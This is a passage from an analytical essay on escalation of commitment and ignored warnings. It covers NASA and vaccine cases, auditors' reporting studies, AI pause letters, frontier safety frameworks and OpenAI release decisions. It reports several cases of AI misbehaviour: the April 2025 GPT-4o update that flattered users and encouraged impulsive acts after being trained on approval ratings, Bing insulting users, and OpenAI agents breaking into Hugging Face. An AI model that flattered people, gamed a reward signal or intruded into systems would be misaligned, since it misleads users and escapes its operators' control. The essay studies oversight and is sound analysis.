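The decision to license the vaccine does not clearly meet the test for escalation. The government and the public were heavily committed to it, and officials could have waited. But if Eddy's warning never reached the people who recommended the licence, they lacked the clear bad news that the test requires. Her superiors did have very clear bad news, because a paralysed monkey suggested live virus in a vaccine that was supposed to contain none. They could also have asked for more tests.

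Delaying the whole vaccine might also have been a mistake. The United States recorded more than 38,000 cases of polio in 1954, and the disease was worst in summer, so a delay of several months would have left many children unprotected. The better choice was to license the vaccine but hold any batch that had not passed a sufficiently sensitive test for live virus. Officials could then have held Cutter's doses and released those from manufacturers with safer batches.

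Whether a pause would have exposed the fault depended on the kind of test done during it. Inspectors who visited Cutter's factory after the outbreak reportedly found nothing wrong with its production methods. A pause to inspect the factory would therefore have delayed the vaccine without finding the fault, whereas tests on more monkeys might have found it. *The Cutter Incident* credits the episode with leading to effective federal regulation of vaccines.

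### Starliner: a launch and then a hold

Boeing developed Starliner under contract to carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. Starliner's first uncrewed test in 2019 ended early, and Aerospace America traces a series of anomalies back to that flight. A second uncrewed test in 2022 reached the station, although some thrusters failed on the way.

In May 2024, engineers preparing Starliner for its first flight with a crew found a small helium leak. Starliner uses helium to push propellant to its thrusters. They traced the leak to a seal on one thruster, and replacing the seal would have meant taking the capsule off the rocket. NASA and Boeing decided that the leak was stable and that Starliner could cope with a much larger one. Two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, took off on 5 June.

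More leaks appeared in orbit, and five of Starliner's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters shut down as it approached the station. The crew docked after controllers got four of them working again. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. The mission was planned for 8 to 14 days and lasted 93, according to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

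NASA published its investigation report on Starliner's crewed flight test in February 2026. The investigators finished it in November 2025 and examined the organisation and its culture as well as the hardware, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) quotes NASA administrator Jared Isaacman as saying that Boeing built the spacecraft but "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space." He blamed decision-making and leadership more than engineering. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes a climate in which managers ignored dissenting views and people berated safety engineers.

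NASA also reclassified the flight as a type A mishap, its most serious category, which involves a death or more than $2 million in damage. Starliner's costs were over a hundred times that threshold, but NASA did not at first call the flight a mishap. Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation. In effect, NASA had recorded a near miss as something closer to a success, much as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment did.

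His account deserves some caution. He took over after the flight, so he was criticising other people's decisions when he already knew the outcome, and he had flown twice with SpaceX, Boeing's rival. A meeting can also be unpleasant and still reach the right decision. Boeing responded that the report would reinforce its efforts to improve safety.

The Starliner launch looks like escalation, though this is less certain than for Challenger because there is no similar estimate of the risk that NASA should have seen. The helium leak alone doesn't show escalation, since engineers had identified it and calculated a large margin, and the thrusters turned out to be the greater danger. But the thrusters had also given trouble in 2022, and together with the earlier tests this was bad news. NASA also had little need to hurry, because SpaceX was already carrying its astronauts to the station. A second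 spacecraft was valuable as a backup, but would have been nearly as valuable a few months later.

The decision to bring Starliner home empty was a hold, and it kept astronauts Wilmore and Williams in space until March 2025. NASA left two people off the next SpaceX flight to make room for them. Starliner landed safely in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams would probably have been fine aboard it.

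The hold was justified by what NASA knew in August, although the safe landing made it look needless afterward. Engineers could not confidently predict how the damaged thrusters would behave on the way down, and another spacecraft could bring the crew home. The landing does not prove that the hold was a mistake, just as a safe shuttle flight with a burned O-ring did not prove that the joint was sound. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, said that the losses of Challenger and Columbia had influenced the decision.

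### The flights missing from the inquiries

Accident inquiries like these can't show how often a warning before a launch is right. But even the Challenger inquiry includes warnings of harm that didn't occur. The ice that worried Rockwell did no harm. Mulloy had waived the O-ring constraint for six flights before Challenger, and all six landed safely. The waivers looked reckless after the accident, but a week earlier that record would have made them look harmless.

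Investigators pay even less attention to launches that are called off. On 27 January 1986, NASA postponed Challenger's launch because of strong crosswinds at the launch site. Nobody has much reason to ask whether the delay was necessary, but it moved the launch to the next morning, when the O-rings were at 31°F.

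## What happens to advice to stop?

The engineers' warning about Challenger's O-rings never reached Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Warnings can also fail at other points. Someone who sees a problem may say nothing, play it down, or tell a person who has no power to stop the project. Someone with that power may hear the warning but give it too little weight, or accept it and go ahead anyway.

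If a warning has an 80% chance of getting past each of these five points, its chance of getting past all five is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. An organisation can therefore lose most of its warnings even if nobody in it is unusually timid or stubborn.

### Warnings that never arrive

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass bad news upwards the mum effect. Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, looked for it among information systems auditors, who check on software projects. They are a good group to study because reporting trouble is supposed to be part of their job. In an earlier survey, auditors mostly agreed that they should detect and report escalating projects, with an average score of 4.13 out of 5.

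Keil interviewed 42 auditors by telephone about one project each, and asked roughly 30 of them about whistle-blowing. Many were unwilling to blow the whistle. One said that telling an executive vice-president to kill a project he had championed for years would "probably be career suicide". Another, who had ended up unemployed after blowing the whistle, had a house and a family and would not risk it again. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, add that people who report bad news often lose face.

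These interviews show that a formal duty to report doesn't protect auditors from the personal consequences of reporting. They can't show how common silence is, because Keil chose from auditors who had volunteered for a follow-up study and stopped interviewing when he was learning nothing new.

A warning can also become milder on its way up, even if every version of it is true. At the pump company, a technician might write, "The alarm stayed silent three times and we don't know why." Her manager might shorten this to "three alarm events under investigation", which would no longer worry anyone, and the chairman's summary might then say that the alarm passed 99.9% of its tests.

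Some of Keil's cases were cruder than this. At one company, the vice-president for information systems told the chief executive there was no problem while his own staff were saying there was one. An auditor on the project bypassed him and wrote to more senior executives. At another company, senior managers heard the auditors' warning alongside more cheerful accounts from the people running the project, and did not believe the problems were so serious. Keil, Smith and colleagues say in *Why didn't somebody tell me?* that senior management can take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware that a large project has gone wrong.

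Sometimes the reporting line gets in the way of advice to stop. One auditor said that you have a problem if you report to "the guy who's running the project". At another company, an audit manager feared that a new system could crash the core of the business. The manager went to the audit director, the two took the case higher, and the board of directors cancelled the project. The auditor said that executive management's trust had helped a lot.

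### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Keil and his colleague Daniel Robey introduced the term "deaf effect" for cases where a decision maker receives a risk warning but fails to act on it. In *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, Sarens and Nuijten (2016) collected 11 examples from senior auditors in the Netherlands and sorted the managers' behaviour into three kinds: not hearing the warning, ignoring it and overruling it.

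Some managers avoided warnings by making themselves unavailable. One manager didn't answer an auditor's calls, but when the auditor asked a colleague to ring, the manager picked up within two seconds. A risk director invited an auditor to his office, listened kindly and said how much he valued the work, and it took the auditor a while to realise that nothing would come of these meetings. Other managers said auditors were too far from the project to understand it.

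Overruling a warning could look like diligence. One auditor's note was withheld from the project's steering committee because it supposedly needed more recent data. He had to do more interviews, which delayed the warning until it no longer mattered. The same could easily happen to a safety engineer, because a careful person finds it hard to refuse a request for better evidence.

Most of the 11 warnings eventually had some effect. Companies stopped three of the projects and redirected or restructured five others, and in four of these eight cases they also replaced managers. Often somebody more senior than the manager who had ignored the warning had stepped in. But Sarens and Nuijten deliberately left out cases in which the auditor turned out to be badly informed or the project succeeded after managers ignored the advice, so their cases don't show how often such warnings are right.

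Decision makers may resist advice to stop even when it comes from someone senior. Keil retells the case of Taurus, a project to automate settlement at the London Stock Exchange. The exchange's chief executive warned about the project, but the other decision makers still looked for reasons to continue.

### Who gets a hearing

Experiments can vary the messenger while keeping the bad news the same. In Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, students played a decision maker who hears from an auditor that a project is in trouble. Some learned that the auditor tended to "cry wolf". Students who thought the auditor was credible found the message more relevant, and those who found it more relevant were more willing to change course.

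In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) varied the messenger's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's role. People were more likely to ignore a messenger who lacked credibility or whose role did not include reporting problems. Men saw less risk than women did and were more likely to ignore the message. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) describes an experiment that varied the same two factors, in which 105 undergraduates chose between putting a system into use and holding it for more tests. Both credibility and role affected how relevant the message seemed. The two studies share an author and a design, so their results may not be independent evidence.

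The finding about roles matters at a safety gate, because the first person to see a fault may be a technician or a nurse whose job description doesn't mention reporting it. The same warning would probably be taken more seriously if it came from the chief engineer.

*Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments on how a decision maker's view of the messenger affects the response to a warning. People who saw the messenger as a partner found the warning more relevant, perceived more risk and were less willing to continue the project than people who saw the messenger as an opponent. The difference was smaller when the scenario described the outcomes as losses instead of gains, and larger when people felt they had a lot of control over the project.

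*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* reports a similar experiment. Ninety-three accounting students at a Belgian university each played the owner of a pension-information project at an insurance company, and 78 gave usable answers. In the scenario, an auditor had found serious problems and advised them to redirect the project. Some students read that the auditor was a "trusted partner" who helped project owners to succeed, while others read that he had a long history of working against project teams and embarrassing their owners.

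The students who saw Johnson as a partner were much less willing to continue. The standardised regression coefficient was −0.41, equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations between the two groups. This effect is large, but the researchers used strong wording to produce it. The second description called Johnson, in capital letters, an opponent who was not to be trusted. Students who then distrusted him may only have been following instructions, and it can be sensible to pay less attention to an untrustworthy adviser. People at a real company rarely have such clear opinions of an auditor.

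The experiment also varied whether the executive board backed the auditors, which on average made no detectable difference. The board's backing seemed to help when Johnson was an opponent and to do harm when he was a partner, perhaps because it made a friendly adviser seem less friendly. Each of the four groups had only about 20 students, so this result needs repeating before any company changes its reporting lines because of it.

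These experiments measure how willing people are to continue after a warning, not whether they should have stopped. They therefore don't distinguish a student who weighed the warning carefully and rejected it from one who ignored it. NASA's Michael Griffin also heard the objections to launching Discovery and overruled them, which was at least defensible. Better communication is unlikely to change the decision of a panel that has understood the risk and still goes ahead.

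### Why a manager trusts his own estimate

Decision makers tend to move too little towards an adviser's view, even when they like and believe her. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to make an estimate, showed them someone else's, and let them revise their own. In three studies, people gave their own estimate more weight than the adviser's. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but usually can't see all the reasons behind someone else's.

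The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from their own first estimate to the adviser's that a person moves after hearing the advice. Someone who starts at 10, hears 20 and settles on 13 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, which is fairly typical in experiments that measure it. If the two people are equally well informed, moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

This can change a decision at a gate. Suppose the pump company's chairman thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a serious fault and his chief engineer thinks it is 6%. If the chairman gives the engineer's estimate a weight of 0.3, he raises his own to 2.15%. In the earlier model, holding was worthwhile above about 2.6%, so he launches. If he had moved halfway, to 3.25%, he would have held. He should probably move even further, since the engineer knows more about alarms.

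Yaniv found in later work that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. An engineer who agrees with the chairman may therefore influence him more than one who disagrees because of something the chairman hasn't seen. Discounting extreme advice protects people from advisers who are badly wrong, but it also reduces the influence of warnings that could change a decision.

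### What a warning is worth

Managers have reasons not to stop every time someone advises it. They hear many warnings, and most may turn out to be wrong even if the adviser is good. The proportion of wrong warnings depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of releases that have a serious fault.

The table shows what would happen over 10,000 releases, at three base rates of faults, if an adviser warned about 90% of faulty releases and 10% of sound ones.

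| Releases with a serious fault | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

The adviser is equally skilled in every row. With a break-even point of 2.6%, the panel should launch despite her warning in the first row and hold in the other two. In the middle row, her warnings are wrong 11 times out of 12, but the panel should still heed them because a hold does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

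The panel may find this hard to keep up. At a base rate of 1%, there is a 42% chance that ten warnings in a row from her will all be false. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. So after ten false alarms the panel may dismiss an adviser whose next warning deserves as much weight as her first.

Suppose a more nervous adviser warns about every faulty release, but also about half of the sound ones. At the same 1% base rate, only 2% of her warnings are correct. This is below the break-even point, so the panel should ignore her even though she never misses a fault. Over 10,000 releases, following the first adviser would gain 46,800 in the units of the earlier model, while following the second would lose 25,000.

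Her nervousness may be a response to her incentives. Suppose that silence about a real fault would cost her L in blame, and a false alarm would cost her k. She does better to warn when the chance of a fault is above

k ÷ (k + L)

If an adviser faces no penalty for false alarms, she should warn whenever there is any chance of a fault. But if the penalty for a false alarm is nine times the penalty for a missed fault, she should keep quiet unless she is more than 90% sure there is a fault. Some of Keil's auditors were in roughly that position. The penalty for a false alarm should be small but not zero, about 1/37 of the penalty for a missed fault, so that her threshold matches the panel's 2.6%.

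Auditors who look for fraud may be penalized too heavily for it. In a University of Illinois News Bureau article, the researcher Peecher says that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, and then learn not to raise false alarms. Raising a suspicion brings extra work, legal risk and probably the loss of the client, so experienced auditors can come to see more innocence than there is.

The base rate also limits how far findings from software projects apply to safety gates. Auditors surveyed in the 1990s thought that 30–40% of information systems projects escalate. If 35% of projects are in serious trouble, 83% of the first adviser's warnings are correct, and a manager has little excuse for ignoring them. Serious faults should be much rarer in a product that has already passed several tests, so a larger share of the warnings a safety manager hears from equally good engineers will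 be false alarms.

False alarms are also hard to count. A manager could have recorded a false alarm for each shuttle flight that landed safely under the O-ring waivers, even though the engineers were right about the joint every time.

### Public advice to pause AI

Inside a company, the person who sees a problem usually tries to reach one manager or panel. People who want AI developers to slow down have also appealed to the public, which bypasses the reporting line but makes it less clear who is supposed to act.

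On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. It wanted the laboratories to use the pause to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

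No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a concession. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Other critics, including the researcher Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harm AI was already causing.

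The letter had two weaknesses as advice to stop. No recipient could grant the whole request, because each laboratory could stop only its own training. The letter also set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when to resume. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable, but did not say who would judge this or on what evidence. That makes the proposal closer to a delay than a pause. The letter did draw attention to the risks and may have helped create interest in the first international AI safety summit that November, though ChatGPT's popularity would probably have created that interest anyway.

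The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 did not ask anyone to pause. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, and they were trying to reduce the cost of speaking up. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
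- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied to the letter that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The month before, after press reports, it had said it would release most former employees from agreements not to criticise it. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of large AI developers when they report catastrophic risks, and requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law is close to part of what the signatories wanted, although it is hard to say how much their letter contributed. Both changes address the mum effect by making it safer to speak up, but they don't address the deaf effect because neither obliges anyone to act on a warning.

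In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about how fast the most capable models were advancing. These signatories were harder to dismiss as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. But their signatures were not all independent warnings, because colleagues read the same results and talk to each other, and signing is less risky when many others have signed.

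Resigning is a greater personal sacrifice than giving advice. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In September, NDTV reported that another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had quit before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Their complaints differed, so it would be a mistake to count them as three requests for a pause.

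Coxon apparently gave up money to deliver his warning, which is good evidence that he believed it but much weaker evidence that he was right. The drawback of resigning is that a person who has left no longer sees the next test results and can't object at the next gate.

Company leaders responded in September. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

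The employees' letter may have influenced these promises, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July, which gave executives a separate reason to act. Evaluators inside a company could notice problems that employees are afraid to report. Whether that helps will depend on whom the evaluators report to and whether that person can stop a release.

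## What must an AI model pass before release, and what has got through?

The people who can stop an AI company from releasing a model are nearly always its own executives. Leading developers publish rules for these decisions, called frontier safety frameworks, which set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. The rules are fairly clear about who decides, but less clear about who could overrule that person. They also concentrate on a few catastrophic dangers, so a model can pass every check and still behave badly. Three releases of OpenAI's models have drawn complaints that a check failed, though none is a clear case of escalation of commitment.

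### Four gates

The first check comes before training, when there is no model to test, so developers have to rely on forecasts and on tests during the training run. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards at High before it deploys a model. At Critical it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

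OpenAI has since proposed a stricter check on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In November 2026 the Russian news site The Insider reported that OpenAI now requires an approved safety justification for any research job in which a model carries out tasks by itself, as an agent.

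The second gate comes before the company's own staff use the model for practical work. It matters because a model that can operate computers can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), outsiders know much less about decisions to deploy models internally than about public releases. The paper cites researchers who suspect that many companies have no real procedure for these internal decisions, although companies often use their most advanced models internally first.

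The third gate comes before a limited release, such as a trial with a small share of users, and the fourth before general release. OpenAI's three stages group both releases under external deployment, although exposure increases most when a model goes from a few thousand users to hundreds of millions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, rules out external release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, unlike in the Challenger teleconference, although OpenAI itself judges what risk is acceptable.

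Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and that safety experts disagreed about the framework that replaced this rule. The old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, and the new framework also allows release only with sufficient safeguards, so the difference in strictness is smaller than it sounds. But the new framework replaced a fixed grade with a judgement about which safeguards are sufficient. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

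### Who can say no

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of these rules. The Anthropic column below describes version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 until Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
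| Who assesses | Company staff, then an internal Safety Advisory Group | Company staff, who report on capabilities and safeguards | The company, with no named body |
| What they measure | Capability against High and Critical, and whether safeguards are sufficient | Capability against set thresholds, and whether safeguards meet the matching standard | Capability against "Critical Capability Levels", and whether safeguards are sufficient |
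| Who decides | "OpenAI Leadership" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can check them | A board committee, which can reverse a decision | The board and a separate trust, which receive the reports | Not specified |
| Can an outsider block release? | No | No | No |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues point out that these leaders can also decide without the group. The board committee's power to reverse their decisions is the strongest formal check in the table. It helps only if someone tells the committee about a problem in time, and many warnings at NASA never reached that level.

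Anthropic's version 3 dropped its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company explained why at length. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 replaced the names of three internal councils with the vague phrase in the table. The company may have kept all three, but an outsider can no longer tell which council should have reviewed a model.

Outsiders can advise these companies and sometimes publish what they find. OpenAI says it "may" consult independent experts about a deployment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four organisations access to its internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms for one of them, Apollo Research, that let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The announced terms do not give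 the four organisations the power to stop a release.

### What the law now requires

California requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and a report when they release a new model. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must by law assess and reduce serious risks, and can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their framework to the EU's AI Office and explain in a report on each model why they went ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model.

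Neither law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, whereas a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and a state can sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the company's internal culture puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet. Either action would usually come after release, when the developer may be unable to undo the harm.

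California's fine alone gives a large developer little reason to delay a major product, because a week's delay could cost it more than $1 million. The fine may also encourage companies to promise less, because it applies when they break their own rules.

### Clear procedures and weak checks

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

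Rules for go/no-go decisions were the strongest part of the frameworks' decision procedures. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on them, and six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 75% for stating who decides and on what basis. Scores for checks on the decision maker were far lower:

- The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%.
- Seven companies scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.
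- Seven scored 0% for internal audit.
- All 12 scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Most companies also keep discretion over whether to pause, writing that they "may consider" it or will do so "as appropriate". Some may relax their safeguards if competitors lack them.

These scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model and its test results), although it had promised to share such results. A company that had good safety practices but described them only briefly would score badly. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place, so G42's ranking deserves some caution. The finding that companies have clear procedures but weak checks is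 more reliable, since it holds for most of the 12 companies.

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers usually judge each kind of risk separately when deciding whether it is acceptable, and few explain how they add the risks up. A company that accepts a 1% chance of disaster from each of four independent risks faces a total chance of nearly 4%, which it might have refused if it had considered the total. Ziosi and colleagues also report that developers often leave out safety margins, which allow for errors in testing. OpenAI's May 2026 framework mentions these margins but doesn't give their size.

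Gates also tend to miss dangers that nobody has listed. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for looking for new kinds of risk, and the other three got at most 10%.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Its source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard this from others. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved them later.

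The Wall Street Journal later reported that an OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

The board had no chance to decide, so this was not a waiver. Approval afterwards can't replace a review beforehand, because by then people have already used the model. A small trial may well have been reasonable, and the board might have allowed it. But a company that skips the review when it expects approval will also skip it when that expectation is wrong.

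On the known facts, the test in India does not meet the definition of escalation. Microsoft was committed through its heavy investment in OpenAI, and it could have waited for the review, but nobody has reported that it had clear bad news about the model before the test began. The failure was that the board had a right to review the model but apparently no authority to stop a launch that went ahead without its review.

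Microsoft's wider release of the new Bing in February 2023 is a stronger candidate. By then at least one user in India had complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot was rude. After the launch it insulted some users and declared its love for a journalist, and within about ten days Microsoft limited the length of conversations. If the people who approved the launch had seen a pattern of such complaints, they had bad news and could have set that limit beforehand. But the public record doesn't show how many complaints there were or who read them. It is also unclear whether waiting would have been much better, because Microsoft began with a waiting list and could change the product at any time.

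### GPT-4o and a week of safety tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, the company had invited staff to a launch party. One person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process".

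OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that the tests took one week, which was enough time to complete them. The person conceded that the schedule was tight and that this was not the best way to do it.

Both sides could be right, because a team can run every test on its list and still have no time to check odd results or repeat a test that went wrong. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had nine days, worked very long hours and could not double-check their work. It also reported that a later analysis found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards.

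OpenAI had a written readiness criterion by then. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the framework's first version to December 2023 and notes that it limited deployment by risk level. OpenAI allowed deployment only up to medium risk. Its August 2024 report on GPT-4o rated the model medium for persuasion and low in the other categories, so on the published scores the model passed and needed no waiver.

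OpenAI's leaders had committed to a launch date but could have moved it, and the company did hold back some of the model's audio features for more safety work. But the reports don't describe any bad test result that reached the leaders before the launch. The later analysis of persuasion, even if correct, came too late to count as one. Staff did complain about the shortage of time, but that was evidence of a problem with the testing rather than with the model.

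Haste is therefore a better explanation than escalation. The rush probably made the tests less likely to find a real fault, which was a reason to give them another week. It is hard to say whether that week would have been worth the delay without knowing which checks the staff had to skip. The early party invitation suggests that people expected a "go", but it proves little, since NASA also sets a launch date before its readiness review.

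### The update that felt slightly off

The third case is better documented, because OpenAI described it at length soon afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

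OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

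The new model then went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
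| A/B test, which compares versions on a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of its launch process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

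OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' unease alone. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

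The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to judge whether it was good. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and testing. Testing it on a hundred times as many users would not have fixed this, since it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattery.

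Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. The analyst at Interconnects was more sympathetic, because weird models are common in AI development and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. OpenAI had perhaps a hundred or more signals, and most were good. But none of the good signals measured sycophancy, so the testers' vague impression was nearly all the evidence OpenAI had about it.

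Holding the routine update for another week would probably also have done users little harm, because the old version already worked. Suppose the testers' unease had a 1 in 5 chance of reflecting a serious fault, and another week of hands-on testing had a 1 in 2 chance of finding it. By the earlier formula, the week was worth taking if the fault would do more than ten times as much net harm as the delay. A fault could affect hundreds of millions of people, some of them in distress. OpenAI could limit the harm by withdrawing the update within days, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

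So OpenAI was probably wrong to release the update, although its own estimates of these risks might have been lower. The case for escalation is weaker. The company could have stopped, but "slightly off" is hardly clear bad news, and there is little sign that past investment in the update influenced the decision. Once the news was clear, OpenAI withdrew the update within days instead of defending it, which also counts against escalation. Weak metrics and a habit of giving numbers more weight than experienced people's impressions explain the launch better.

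OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch
- block launches on the basis of people's impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

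The second change matters most, because it allows a tester to stop a launch without first quantifying a suspicion. It will also cause some mistaken holds. How many depends on how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure. Its account also doesn't say how many testers were uneasy this time, who made the final decision, or how strongly the testers' concerns were put to that person. If someone softened those concerns before they reached the decision maker, the new rule will help only if testers can reach that person directly.

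## When have AI developers held back, and what moved them?

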